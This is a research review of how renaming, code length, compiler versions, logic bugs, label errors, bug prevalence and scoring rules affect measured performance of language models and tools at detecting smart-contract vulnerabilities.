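Misleading names reduced performance far more than neutral ones did. GPT-3.5, the fourth model, fell from 93% to 52% on the choice task, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In one completion example, a function that should compute the mean absolute deviation was given names such as `even_odd_count`. GPT-3.5 ignored the calculation already written and produced code that counted even and odd numbers.

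On the choice task, the three models in the table did as well or almost as well with neutral names as with the original ones, so they must have used other information in the code. But they made many more mistakes when the names contradicted that information.

Function names seem to matter most, which fits Salzano and colleagues' focus on signatures. When Shen and colleagues changed a single identifier and asked for a summary of the code, the summaries worsened most if that identifier was the function's name. This was true even though the name appears only about once per function on average, while parameters and variables appear two or three times.

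Names mattered little when the answer was visible in nearby code. Shen and colleagues had models infer the types of 317 variables from code that made each type clear, and renamed only the variable in question. Renaming changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt to reduce the harm from misleading names. One showed models examples with altered names, and the other told them that names might be wrong and had them substitute neutral ones before answering. Some scores improved, but all stayed below those for the original names.

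They also fine-tuned three small models to summarise code with neutral names. This roughly halved the gap in scores between code with original names and code with misleading ones, but the models did somewhat worse on ordinary code. On a 100-point measure of overlap with a human-written summary, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's score rose from 12.3 to 16.0 with misleading names and fell from 22.2 to 20.7 with the original ones. Training on an equal mix of original and neutral names avoided most of that loss but helped less with misleading names.

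### Newer models and comments

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites earlier work in which misleading names harmed small code models more than random strings did. In the paper's own case study, Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed obfuscated code.

Some recent models are still sensitive to names. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) describes a test in which models predict the output of short programs. Renaming the variables cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 99% to about 76%, though the average drop across models was only about 4 points, and another frontier model's accuracy fell less than GPT-5.2's. Other rewrites that preserved the programs' behaviour lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy about as much, so the problem may be unfamiliar code in general rather than names.

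Renaming also hurts vulnerability detection in other languages. *SoK* (2025) reports that it made every model tested on C and C++ worse at detection, and that models with high scores on unmodified code were not reliably more robust.

But renaming can also improve detection. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on rewritten code in four languages, including Solidity. The rewrites ranged from substituting neutral names to changing the program's structure. Detection often got worse, but some changes improved it by removing misleading cues. Results for reentrancy and access control bugs were among those that changed most.

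When renaming corrects some answers and makes others wrong, average accuracy can hide the changes. In an experiment on hardware code, *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) found that renaming raised one small model's accuracy by about 10 points but also made 19.5% of its previously correct answers wrong.

Comments appear to be a weaker cue than names, at least when the model can see the source code. In *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave three AI agents 341 contracts that attackers had exploited, with either original or altered comments. With altered comments, the share of contracts whose cause the agent fully identified fell from 32% to 29% for GLM 5.2 and from 28% to 25% for GPT 5.5, but rose from 14% to 18% for Claude Opus 4.8. In *The Deception Delta*, Schefold (2026) cites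 a larger experiment by Thornton (9,366 trials), in which misleading comments changed detection rates by between −5% and +4%.

Descriptive text matters more when a model has little else to read. Schefold gave 22 models the bytecode of two contracts. Both let a privileged user take all deposits in the same way, but one contained descriptive text and the other only generic error messages. The models detected the problem in 49.8% of runs on the first and 32.1% on the second. In a smaller comparison across several contracts, detection rose from 41.7% with bytecode to 97.9% with source code. Source code restores the names but also makes the program's structure much easier to follow, so this increase does not measure the effect of names alone.

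### Can names explain the gap?

Using names is not in itself a mistake, since developers choose them to describe what code does and human readers rely on them too. Shen and colleagues cite research in which descriptive names helped programmers find defects faster, while misleading cues gave them a wrong first impression. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that misleading names also lead models to make confident errors. A lower score after renaming therefore shows that a model used the names, but not that it ignored the rest of the code.

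Deployed contracts have names too, so cues can explain the gap only if they help less in deployed code. They probably do, because developers name functions after their intended purpose, while a textbook author may name a contract after its bug. A deployed `withdraw` function has the same name whether or not it is vulnerable, and a name like `safeWithdraw` could make a model more likely to judge faulty code safe.

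Names that reveal the bug would also explain why GPT-4o did so well on the 50 textbook contracts that postdate its knowledge cutoff. Newer tutorials can name contracts after their bugs, as older ones did, and a model can use such a name as a clue even if it has never seen the contract.

Function names probably don't explain the whole gap. In Susan and colleagues' experiment, average recall with neutral names was 59% of its level with informative names. The same proportional drop would take GPT-4o's recall on SmartBugs Curated from 47.7% to about 28%, far above the 3.3% that Salzano and colleagues measured on deployed contracts. This estimate is rough because the models, contracts and scoring differ. It may overstate the effect of names, since deployed contracts still have informative ones, or understate it if some of those names are misleading.

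The false alarms on "call" don't explain the loss of recall either, though following keywords could have lowered GPT-4o's precision. A model that flagged every line with that word would still find many reentrancy bugs in deployed code, because an attacker needs an external call to exploit them. GPT-4o found only 4% of these bugs, so something else must have made it miss the rest.

Conventional tools also did much worse on deployed code, although most of them make little or no use of function names. At least part of the difficulty must therefore come from other features of the code.

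A direct test would rename the contracts in both SmartBugs Curated and the deployed sample, and run the same model on all four sets. The contribution of names would be the amount by which the gap shrinks:

Effect of names on the gap = (textbook − deployed, original names) − (textbook − deployed, neutral names)

If names caused the whole gap, the second difference would be close to zero. Susan and colleagues plan to extend their evaluation to real-world contracts, which could provide the missing half of this comparison.

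## How deployed contracts differ from benchmark contracts

Besides having different names, deployed contracts are longer than textbook contracts, contain other kinds of bugs and depend more on outside code, and many use a newer compiler. These differences can all make detection harder, but some can't explain GPT-4o's drop in Salzano and colleagues' main experiment. Both sets of contracts there predate the current compiler generation and have labels from the same DASP categories.

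### Length and branching

Salzano and colleagues compared the two sets by length and by cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program. A function that runs straight from top to bottom scores 1, and each `if` statement or loop adds 1.

| | SmartBugs Curated | 400 deployed contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of lines | 102 | 314 |
| Mean without outliers | 54 | 191 |
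| Longest contract | 2,470 | 4,150 |
| Mean complexity | 15 | 65 |
| Mean without outliers | 6 | 44 |

The rows without outliers describe typical contracts better, because a single 2,470-line contract raises the SmartBugs average by 17 lines. In those rows, the deployed contracts are about 3.5 times as long and seven times as complex as the SmartBugs contracts. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen deployed contract would be more complex than a randomly chosen SmartBugs contract about 94% of the time.

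In a textbook contract with a reentrancy bug, one function sends the payment and updates the balance a few lines later. In a longer contract, the payment may be in a helper function that several others call, and only one of the paths through them may update the balance too late. A detector then has to connect distant lines and check every path. Longer contracts also contain more harmless code that resembles a bug.

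Salzano and colleagues found that the deployed contracts in which GPT-4o had detected a bug were shorter, averaging 214 lines against 314 for the whole sample. Without outliers, the averages were 147 and 191, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.013).

This evidence is only suggestive. GPT-4o's recall on the sample was 3.3%, which left few correct detections to analyse. Most of them were probably unchecked calls, the only category with a recall above 4%, and contracts with that bug may be shorter for unrelated reasons. The sample also includes contracts without any bug, where a correct detection was impossible. Comparing the contracts whose bugs GPT-4o found with those whose bugs it missed would be a better test.

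GPT-4o can find a bug in a long contract, as it did in one of 1,020 lines. If length were the main cause of the gap, GPT-4o should do nearly as well on the shortest deployed contracts as on SmartBugs Curated. Scoring deployed contracts of under 100 lines separately would test this.

### Old bugs under a new compiler

Most contracts in SmartBugs Curated use Solidity 0.4, while current code mostly uses 0.8. The `Overflow_Add` contract, for example, specifies version 0.4.25, in which its line `balance += deposit` can overflow. Version 0.8 has a built-in check that prevents this unless the developer switches it off. With the check on, a model that reports an overflow in the same line is wrong.

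The change affects many older labels. Arithmetic bugs make up 1,405 of the 3,381 labels (42%) in Salzano and colleagues' full dataset. The rule-based tool Slither found 38% of all the labelled bugs, but 61% of those outside the arithmetic category.

In *Logic Meets Magic*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on both versions. Their 0.8 contracts came from Web3Bugs, a collection of bugs from audit contests, and their 0.4 contracts from an older dataset. They rejected SmartBugs Curated because its contracts were too short, averaging 23 lines by their count. They asked the models whether each contract had one named type of bug. The table gives recall and the false-positive rate (FPR); the last row pools the published counts.

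| Model | Arithmetic, 0.4: recall | FPR | Arithmetic, 0.8: recall | FPR | Reentrancy, 0.4: recall | FPR | Reentrancy, 0.8: recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
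| Yi-large | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-plus | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| **All five** | **0.70** | **0.67** | **0.28** | **0.11** | **0.88** | **0.66** | **0.25** | **0.12** |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro kept a high recall on the Solidity 0.8 contracts. But recall alone makes the decline look much worse than it was, because false-positive rates also fell steeply. The models were mainly less likely to report a bug, whether or not there was one. On the 0.4 contracts, they had reported arithmetic bugs almost as often where there were none as where there was one. Between the 0.4 and 0.8 contracts, Youden's J (recall minus the false-positive rate) rose from 0.03 to 0.17 for arithmetic bugs and fell from 0.23 to 0.13 for reentrancy.

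When Xiao and colleagues asked for reasons, the models often cited Solidity 0.8's built-in overflow check. That is a good reason to rule out an overflow, but the arithmetic label in Web3Bugs also covers wrong calculations, which the compiler can't catch. The models often ruled out reentrancy because a contract used a protective library such as ReentrancyGuard. ReentrancyGuard's lock protects only the functions the developer applies it to, so a contract can use the library and still be vulnerable.

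Each recall figure is based on only 12 to 15 bugs, and the contracts for the two Solidity versions come from different datasets with different labels. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have identical counts in all four cells for arithmetic bugs in Solidity 0.8, which may be a copying error. A cleaner test would change only the Solidity version of each contract.

Xiao and colleagues also measured false alarms on 997 files from widely used, audited projects, assuming the files had no notable bugs. When prompted to check whether a contract was vulnerable to any attack, GPT-4o-mini flagged 85% of the files, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%, Qwen-plus 52% and Yi-large 45%.

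Questions about one named bug produced fewer false alarms on the Web3Bugs contracts, but a user would have to ask several of them. If errors were independent, then at GPT-4o-mini's false alarm rates for the six bug types tested, about 58% of contracts with none of those bugs would still get at least one false alarm.

Solidity 0.8 can't have caused GPT-4o's drop on the 400 deployed contracts, because they date from 2019 or earlier and 0.8 came out in December 2020. The compiler version matters more for predicting how well a score on SmartBugs Curated carries over to code developers write today.

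### Bugs in business logic

The DASP categories mostly describe patterns that recur across many contracts, whereas a business-logic bug is a mistake in the rules of one particular application. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (2026) defines such bugs as syntactically correct code that does not behave as its designers intended.

A token contract by Redacted Cartel had a bug of this kind. Token holders can allow someone else to spend a set amount of their tokens, and the function below should reduce that allowance after each transfer. This is a simplified version:

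```solidity
function transferFrom(address owner, address receiver, uint amount) external {
    // the caller needs permission to spend this much
    require(allowed[owner][msg.sender] >= amount);
    // bug: this reads the receiver's allowance, not the caller's
    allowed[owner][msg.sender] = allowed[owner][receiver] - amount;
    move(owner, receiver, amount);
}
```

Suppose Alice has allowed Bob to spend 10 of her tokens. Eve, who has no allowance, calls the function to transfer 0 tokens from Alice to Bob. The check passes because Eve's allowance of 0 covers a transfer of 0. The next statement sets Eve's allowance to Bob's allowance minus the amount transferred, which is 10 − 0 = 10, so Eve can now take 10 of Alice's tokens. The code has no overflow or suspicious external call, so detecting the bug requires understanding what an allowance is for. The bug survived several rounds of auditing,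 and the person who reported it received $560,000.

In *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues estimated how common such bugs are. Their collection, Web3Bugs, contains high-risk bugs from Code4rena, a platform where auditors compete to find bugs in a project before its launch, and from reports on attacks and bug bounties. They also reviewed 37 analysis tools, which together could detect 17 kinds of bug. They called those kinds machine-auditable and all others machine-unauditable.

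| Source | Machine-auditable | Machine-unauditable |
|---|---|---|
| Audit contests, 2021–2022 | 70 (20.5%) | 271 (79.5%) |
| Attacks and bug bounties, 2022 | 9 (20.5%) | 35 (79.5%) |

Conventional tools need a general rule for what counts as wrong behaviour, and few such rules fit an application's own accounting. About 40% of the machine-unauditable bugs were specific to one project. "Unauditable" refers to the tools of 2022, not to language models. Some developers may also have run conventional tools before the contest and fixed some of the easier bugs.

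Professional audits also find a different mix of bugs than SmartBugs Curated contains. Reentrancy accounts for 375 of the 31,165 audit findings in *Tailored Prompts, Targeted Protection*, or 1.2%, and weak randomness for 16. In SmartBugs Curated, about 15% of the labelled bugs are reentrancy and 14% are weak randomness. Many audit findings are minor, such as unclear error messages, so these shares don't show how dangerous each type of bug is.

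### Language models on pattern bugs and logic bugs

*LLM-SmartAudit* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of bug directly. In its system, several instances of a model take roles such as auditor and programmer and discuss a contract. In broad mode they look for any bug, and in targeted mode they go through 40 scenarios, each about one type of bug.

Wei and colleagues ran GPT-4o on short labelled contracts covering ten common bug patterns, and then on 102 projects from Code4rena. The table shows recall, calculated for the labelled set by adding up the published counts.

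| Mode | Labelled contracts: pattern bugs | Contest code: pattern bugs | Contest code: logic bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 88 of 100 (88%) | 92 of 304 (30%) | 110 of 1,104 (10%) |
| Targeted | 98 of 100 (98%) | 147 of 304 (48%) | 525 of 1,104 (48%) |

In broad mode, GPT-4o found pattern bugs three times as often as logic bugs. Targeted mode removed that difference, which suggests the model could recognise many logic bugs when told what to look for. This resembles the renaming experiment by Susan and colleagues, where a descriptive name could serve as the hint. But Wei and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the contest code, and 40 separate checks per contract can produce many false alarms.

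Differences in the kind of bug explain only part of the gap, because recall on pattern bugs also fell by half or more between the labelled contracts and the contest code. A lack of published answers can't explain that fall, because Code4rena had published many of the audit reports before GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, so memorisation could have helped on the contest code too.

The three conventional tools in the comparison, Slither, Mythril and Conkas, found none of the 1,408 contest bugs, although 304 were of kinds such tools should detect. The tools may have failed to process the projects, or the rules for matching their output to the audit reports may have been strict.

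Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shoulders of Giants*, built GiAnt, a corpus of 7,711 findings from Code4rena reports, and tested four models on 386 of its code samples. The models were poor at telling vulnerable samples from clean ones. All four had a Youden's J below 0.2, and GPT-4o flagged about two thirds of the clean samples. GPT-4o's F1 of 0.89 looks much better than older results, but the published rates imply that about 90% of the samples were vulnerable, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.95.

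The same study suggests why logic bugs are hard. With GPT-4o as the judge, the models' explanations of what code does scored between 2.0 and 2.5 out of 5. Their proposed repairs scored between 3.6 and 4.1 when the prompt described the bug. The models seem better at repairing a known fault than at working out what the code is for, although a short sample may not contain enough information to work out its purpose. GiAnt sorts its findings by severity, so it gives no separate scores for pattern and logic bugs. The models tested, which also include GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, are well behind the best of 2026.

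*LogicScan* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model rules to check against. The system collects the checks that 43,749 long-lived, heavily used Ethereum contracts have in common, grouped by type of application. It then uses a language model to identify which of those checks a new contract lacks. It detected 94.3% of the cases in DeFiHacks, a collection of past attacks, and had a false-positive rate of 7.1% on widely used contracts. The model may have known some of these attacks from its training data, but the result still makes it hard to argue that language models cannot find logic bugs.

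### A safe function in an unsafe setting

Some code is correct by itself and dangerous only when combined with other code. Gao and colleagues give the example of the 2023 attack on Euler Finance, a lending application that lost about $197 million. The function below, a simplified version of the one with the bug, lets users donate part of their deposit to the application's reserves.

```solidity
function donate(uint amount) external {
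    require(deposits[msg.sender] >= amount);
    deposits[msg.sender] -= amount;
    reserves += amount;
}
```

This function is safe in a savings contract because users can give away only their own money, and the first line stops them from giving more than they have.

Now put the same function in an application that lends users up to 80% of their deposit. A user deposits 100 tokens, borrows 80 and donates 50. The deposit is down to 50 while the debt is still 80, so nothing backs 30 tokens of the loan. The application needs one more check at the end of the function:

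```solidity
require(loans.isCovered(msg.sender));
```

If a separate contract records the loans, the file with `donate` may not mention them. When a model is given only this file, nothing in its input indicates that a check is missing.

The donation alone costs the user money. The Euler attacker profited by pushing an account into this state, buying its remaining deposit very cheaply through the application's procedure for failed loans, and leaving the unpaid debt behind.

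Price feeds create a similar problem. A lending function may correctly calculate that a user can borrow 80% of a deposit's value, but take the price from an exchange where one large trade can move it. An attacker can drive the price up, borrow against the inflated value and never repay the loan. Price feed manipulation made up 38% of the machine-unauditable exploits in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' collection. The lending function wrongly assumes that the price is reliable, and the evidence against that assumption is in the exchange's code, which belongs to someone else.

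One remedy is to give the model only the relevant surrounding code, so that the rest doesn't distract it. The system in *Tailored Prompts, Targeted Protection* starts from a target function and extracts the functions it calls, the variables it uses, the external contracts it interacts with, and its modifiers, which are reusable checks attached to a function. It also keeps the whole prompt under 4,000 tokens to comply with the limits of OpenAI's API. Across vulnerability categories, GPT-4 averaged a recall of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.87, though its recall on reentrancy was lower, at 0.76.

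This test is easier than an audit because the system already knows which function to check. For rare bugs, some test cases may also have been used to design the prompts. The paper compares prompts with and without worked reasoning but does not test them without the extracted context, so it is unclear how much the context helped. The reentrancy prompt instructs the model to treat any function with a `nonReentrant` lock as safe. Xiao and colleagues found that models missed bugs because they made much the same assumption without being instructed to.

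### Larger context windows and tools

A model's context window is the amount of text it can read at once. GPT-3.5 had a window of 4,096 tokens, and Wei and colleagues needed about 1,000 of those for instructions. The remaining 3,000 or so were too few for 533 of the 6,454 contracts in their contest projects. GPT-4o can read 128,000 tokens and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 2 million, so a single contract is now rarely too long.

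GPT-4o's recall on the 400 deployed contracts was only 3.3%, and a larger context window would not have helped. A contract of 314 lines takes up a few thousand tokens, a small part of the window. The model failed to pick out the relevant lines even though it could read all the code.

Large context windows should help more with bugs that span several files. The contest projects had 63 contracts on average, most of them under 3,000 tokens, so a model with a large window can often read the whole project. In the lending example, it would then see the contract that records the loans.

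Tools let a model look for this context itself. Huang and colleagues describe a shift from testing models on isolated snippets to testing agents that explore whole code repositories. SCONE-bench, a newer benchmark, gives agents tools and a local blockchain. An agent can open the file that defines a modifier or search for every function that changes a deposit. It can also compile a contract with the right version of Solidity and try an attack on a local copy. If the compiler's check blocks an overflow, the attack fails and the agent can drop the false alarm.

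Tools address compiler versions and missing context more directly than business logic, because running a contract shows what it does but the agent still has to know what the contract should do. An agent can recognise theft fairly easily because the attacker ends up with more money than before, but a bug that slowly credits interest to the wrong users leaves no such obvious sign.

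## Rare bugs, wrong labels and scoring rules

Long code and unfamiliar kinds of bug make detection harder, but a detector's scores can also fall when it works as well as before. Precision drops when a smaller share of contracts have the bug, even if the detector catches the same share of bugs and flags the same share of clean contracts.

### Precision when bugs are rare

Suppose a detector has recall r and false-positive rate f, and a share p of the contracts have the bug. This share is the prevalence. The detector correctly reports r × p of all contracts and wrongly reports f × (1 − p) of them, so:

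precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

In the replication by Iuliano and colleagues, GPT-4 had a recall of 0.97 and a false-positive rate of 0.43 for reentrancy. The table applies these two rates to 100,000 contracts at different prevalences.

| Contracts with reentrancy | Correct reports | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 in 142 | 21,200 | 33,600 | 39% | 97% | 55% |
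| 1 in 100 | 970 | 42,600 | 2.2% | 97% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97 | 43,000 | 0.23% | 97% | 0.45% |
| 1 in 4,100 | 24 | 43,000 | 0.06% | 97% | 0.11% |

The top row uses the prevalence in SmartBugs Curated, based on counts by Ferreira and colleagues. F1 falls from 55% to almost nothing in the other rows, although the detector is the same. Youden's J stays at 0.54 in every row because it depends only on recall and the false-positive rate.

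When GPT-4 reports reentrancy, the odds that the contract has it rise by a factor of r/f (recall divided by false-positive rate), or about 2.3. That is useful if the odds were already close to even, but not if they were one in thousands. For half of its reports to be correct, a detector with high recall needs a false-positive rate about equal to the bug's prevalence, or about 1% if one contract in 100 has the bug.

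GPT-4 is much better at ruling reentrancy out. When it reports none, the odds fall by a factor of 19 (0.57 divided by 0.03).

The calculation assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 0.43 on other code, and it may not. The negative examples are contracts with other bugs, chosen by the same method as in the study by Chen and colleagues. Nearly half of them have an unchecked call, the kind of statement that leads a model to report reentrancy. The rate could be lower on contracts that never call external code, or higher on long contracts with many calls.

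### Reentrancy in 139,424 deployed contracts

The bottom row of the table uses a measured prevalence. In *Turn the Rudder*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2023) collected 230,548 contracts from Etherscan and removed duplicates, leaving 139,424. Five conventional tools flagged 21,212 of these for reentrancy, but a manual check confirmed the bug in only 34, or one in 4,100 of the deduplicated contracts.

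Results for individual tools show how low a false-positive rate has to be when vulnerable contracts are rare. Mythril wrongly flagged 19% of the contracts it could analyse, and only 26 of its 15,500 reports were right (0.17% precision). Smartian wrongly flagged only 0.015%, and 7 of its 22 reports were right (32% precision), but it found just 7 of the 34 contracts confirmed to be vulnerable.

Rarity affects human reviewers too. Zheng and colleagues had pairs of students examine the flagged contracts. All 48 students had passed a 15-contract test without a mistake. Both students in a pair reported reentrancy in 97 contracts, but two experienced doctoral students rejected at least 83 of these reports (86%). The pairs had jointly misjudged only about 0.4% of the clean contracts, but these errors outnumbered the correct reports because so few contracts were vulnerable.

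The prevalence of one in 4,100 is a minimum. Zheng and colleagues did not check contracts that no tool had flagged, and the tools found nothing in contracts that attackers had recently exploited through reentrancy. The pairs of students may also have missed some bugs. Doctoral students rechecked 377 of the 20,626 contracts the pairs had judged clean and found no mistakes, but that result is still compatible with about 160 missed bugs. Adding those would raise the prevalence to about one in 700.

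Many of the false alarms involved a safeguard elsewhere in the contract. In a sample of 392 false alarms, more than half were on code that an attacker could not re-enter, usually because only the owner could call the function. Others were on functions that an attacker could re-enter without gaining anything.

### Errors in the ZEUS labels

Wrong labels can also make a score misleading. Labeling harmless code as vulnerable lowers a good detector's measured recall, and leaving real bugs unlabeled lowers its measured precision, because correct reports of those bugs count as false alarms.

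Salzano and colleagues found both missed bugs and false reports of bugs in the dataset published with the ZEUS tool. They reviewed 538 of its contracts, 231 labelled safe and 307 unsafe, and found bugs in 49 of the safe ones. Their breakdown by category lists only 47 missed bugs, including 29 unchecked calls and 14 arithmetic bugs. They also rejected 94 reported bugs, including 37 in arithmetic and 36 in time manipulation.

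After the review, 311 contracts counted as vulnerable and 227 as clean. These totals imply that about 45 of the contracts labelled unsafe had no bug:

| | Review found a bug | Review found no bug |
|---|---|---|
| **ZEUS label: unsafe** | 262 | 45 |
| **ZEUS label: safe** | 49 | 182 |

A detector that agrees with the review on every contract would have a precision of 262/311 = 84%, a recall of 262/307 = 85% and an F1 of 85% when scored against the old labels. A detector that repeats the old labels would score 100%, although it would be wrong about 94 contracts.

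The review is not beyond dispute either. One of the missed bugs is in this function:

```solidity
function flush() onlyowner {
    owner.send(this.balance);
}
```

The function ignores the result of `send()`, so it fits the definition of an unchecked call. But if the payment fails, the money stays in the contract and the owner can try again. An auditor might mention this as poor style or leave it out. Since 29 of the 47 missed bugs are unchecked calls, the error count depends partly on how strictly one applies the definition.

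False labels distort scores more when the bug is rare. If 10 of 1,000 contracts have a bug and the labeller wrongly marks 1% of the others as buggy, the dataset has about ten false bug labels and ten correct ones. A perfect detector then has a measured recall of about 50%.

### Labels from other detection tools

Checking contracts by hand is slow, so the makers of many large datasets run existing tools and use their reports as labels. *Robust Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection via Contrastive Learning-Enhanced Granular-ball Training* (2026) calls the resulting label errors a practical issue for the field. According to Salzano and colleagues' overview of datasets, tools produced the labels for SmartBugs Results (47,587 contracts), Smart Sanctuary (about 50,000) and several smaller collections.

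*SmartBugBert* (2025) describes one such dataset and a detector trained on it. The researchers labelled 9,346 contracts with existing tools and dropped those with no findings, leaving 6,157. According to Salzano and colleagues, the reentrancy labels came from Oyente and the detector reached an F1 of 91%. A high score on such labels mainly shows that a model has learned to predict what the tools report. In Zheng and colleagues' collection, only 25 of Oyente's 513 reentrancy reports were correct, so a model that imitated Oyente perfectly would have had a precision of 5% there.

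Some dataset makers combine several tools by voting, but the labels depend heavily on the voting rule. In *An Automated Vulnerability Detection Framework for Smart Contracts* (2023), Vandal reported reentrancy in 104,757 contracts, Oyente in 2,784 and Mythril in 78. The paper's union set counts a contract as vulnerable if any of the three tools reports the bug, which gives at least 104,757 vulnerable contracts. Its majority set requires two tools to agree, which gives at most 2,862. A detector that flagged exactly the majority set would have 100% recall on that set and less than 3% on the union set.

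Voting can also remove real bugs. *ScrawlD* (2022) accepts a bug only if at least half of the tools report it on the same line. If one tool reports a reentrancy bug at the payment and another reports it at the late balance update, their votes are counted separately and the bug may be rejected. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that the tools share, either. *Vulnerable Smart Contract Function Locating Based on Multi-Relational Nested Graph Convolutional Network* (2023), which uses a majority vote, lists labelling errors as the main external threat to its results.

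### Hints in the prompt

Many tests list the possible bugs, whereas auditors have to decide for themselves what to look for. *Generative Large Language Model usage in Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Ince, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such a list on GPTLens, a system in which one model instance audits a contract and another criticises the findings. When GPTLens ran with GPT-4o on a set of vulnerable contracts, listing the bug types in the prompt raised average recall over eight types from 24% to 48%.

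The largest change was in unchecked calls:

| Unchecked calls | Without list | With list |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Precision | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| False-positive rate (calculated) | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Youden's J (calculated) | 0.02 | 0.46 |

Accuracy fell even though the system became much better at telling contracts with the bug from those without it. The published figures imply that only about 5% of the contracts had an unchecked call, so a program that never reported one would be about 95% accurate.

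Some prompts even name the bug to look for. According to Ince and colleagues, David and colleagues gave the model this information along with the contract in an earlier study of 52 attacked projects. When Ince and colleagues reused those prompts on their own contracts, the model found every unchecked call, but only 7% of its reports of that bug were right.

Hints also help agents. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that extra context from humans raised one agent's score for carrying out attacks in EVMbench from 65.2% to 95.7%.

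A test can fairly name bug types if the finished product does the same, since a program can easily work through a checklist. The test should then count the false alarms from every question on the list. It should also include bugs not on the list, because a real project may have them.

### Selected files and lenient matching

Dozono and colleagues gave models only the files that a fix later changed, which removes the search for the right file and most opportunities for false alarms. The projects in Wei and colleagues' contest code average 63 contracts. If a detector raises a false alarm in one contract out of ten, the 62 contracts without the bug in question would add about six false alarms, and a test on the faulty contract alone would count none of these.

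Dozono and colleagues also use a lenient scoring rule, which counts naming any one of the changed methods as a hit. Developers often change several methods in one fix, and some of those may have changed only to match the new code. If a file has 20 methods and the fix changes five, a program that names three at random will include at least one changed method 60% of the time. An auditor would also have to explain what is wrong so that the developers could repair it.

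Leaving false alarms out of the score makes a test easier still. EVMbench measures detection by recall alone, so an agent that reports five real bugs and 500 false ones scores the same as one that reports only the five real bugs. Peng and colleagues used the same scoring in their own tests, and they warn that the practical gap is therefore probably wider than the one they measured.

Recall is still useful, since a developer may accept many false alarms to avoid losing millions of dollars. But someone has to read the reports, and a benchmark that doesn't count false alarms doesn't measure that work.

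### RealVuln and safe code that looks vulnerable

A test can measure false alarms directly by including safe code that resembles a bug. Pellew and Raza (2026) did this for Python web applications in *RealVuln*. They collected 26 small programs deliberately written with bugs for teaching and hacking contests, and labelled 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps, which are sections of code that look vulnerable but are safe. In one trap, a login function passes the user's input to a database query. This looks like SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into the query, but the database library treats the input only as data.

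Pellew and Raza tested 15 scanners in March 2026. They work for Kolega.Dev, which makes one of the scanners. A report counts as a hit if it names the right file, an acceptable type of bug and a line within ten lines of the labelled code. The table shows nine of the results in percent.

| Scanner | Kind | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | Security product using a language model | 38.8 | 80.9 | 52.4 | 73.0 |
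| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General-purpose model | 78.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General-purpose model | 77.4 | 49.1 | 60.1 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General-purpose model | 79.0 | 45.6 | 57.8 | 47.7 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | General-purpose model | 92.7 | 26.3 | 41.0 | 28.4 |
| Semgrep | Rule-based tool | 20.5 | 17.5 | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Snyk | Rule-based tool | 28.2 | 16.7 | 21.0 | 17.4 |
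| SecLab Taskflow Agent | Security agent using GPT-5.4 | 60.5 | 7.7 | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| SonarQube | Rule-based tool | 61.1 | 6.5 | 11.8 | 7.1 |

F3 is a version of F1 that gives recall nine times the weight of precision:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

The ranking depends on the choice of score. Kolega.Dev comes first by F3 but sixth by F1, behind five general-purpose models. Pellew and Raza made F3 their main score because a missed bug can cost far more than a false alarm. This is reasonable, but it also favours their own product. They published the labels, the scanner output and the scoring code, so others can rank the scanners differently.

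Unfinished runs also affected the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 19 of the 26 programs, and the scoring treated the other seven as if the model had found nothing in them. The SecLab agent completed all 26 but examined only three to five kinds of threat in each, which helps explain its low recall.

Pellew and Raza don't report how often each scanner flagged the traps. Their published rates imply that Grok 4.20 raised only about 14 false alarms in total, so it flagged at most 12% of the traps. Sonnet 4.6 raised about 92, but the rates don't show how many of those were traps.

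Even with traps, RealVuln has far more bugs per line than ordinary software. Its programs have about 20,000 lines, with one labelled bug for every 30. If the same amount of code had five bugs and Sonnet 4.6 kept its recall and its 92 false alarms, its precision would fall from 79% to about 3%. Kolega.Dev, with about 860 false alarms, would fall from 39% to about 0.5%. These are rough estimates, because the tools might raise fewer false alarms in code that isn't full of deliberate mistakes.

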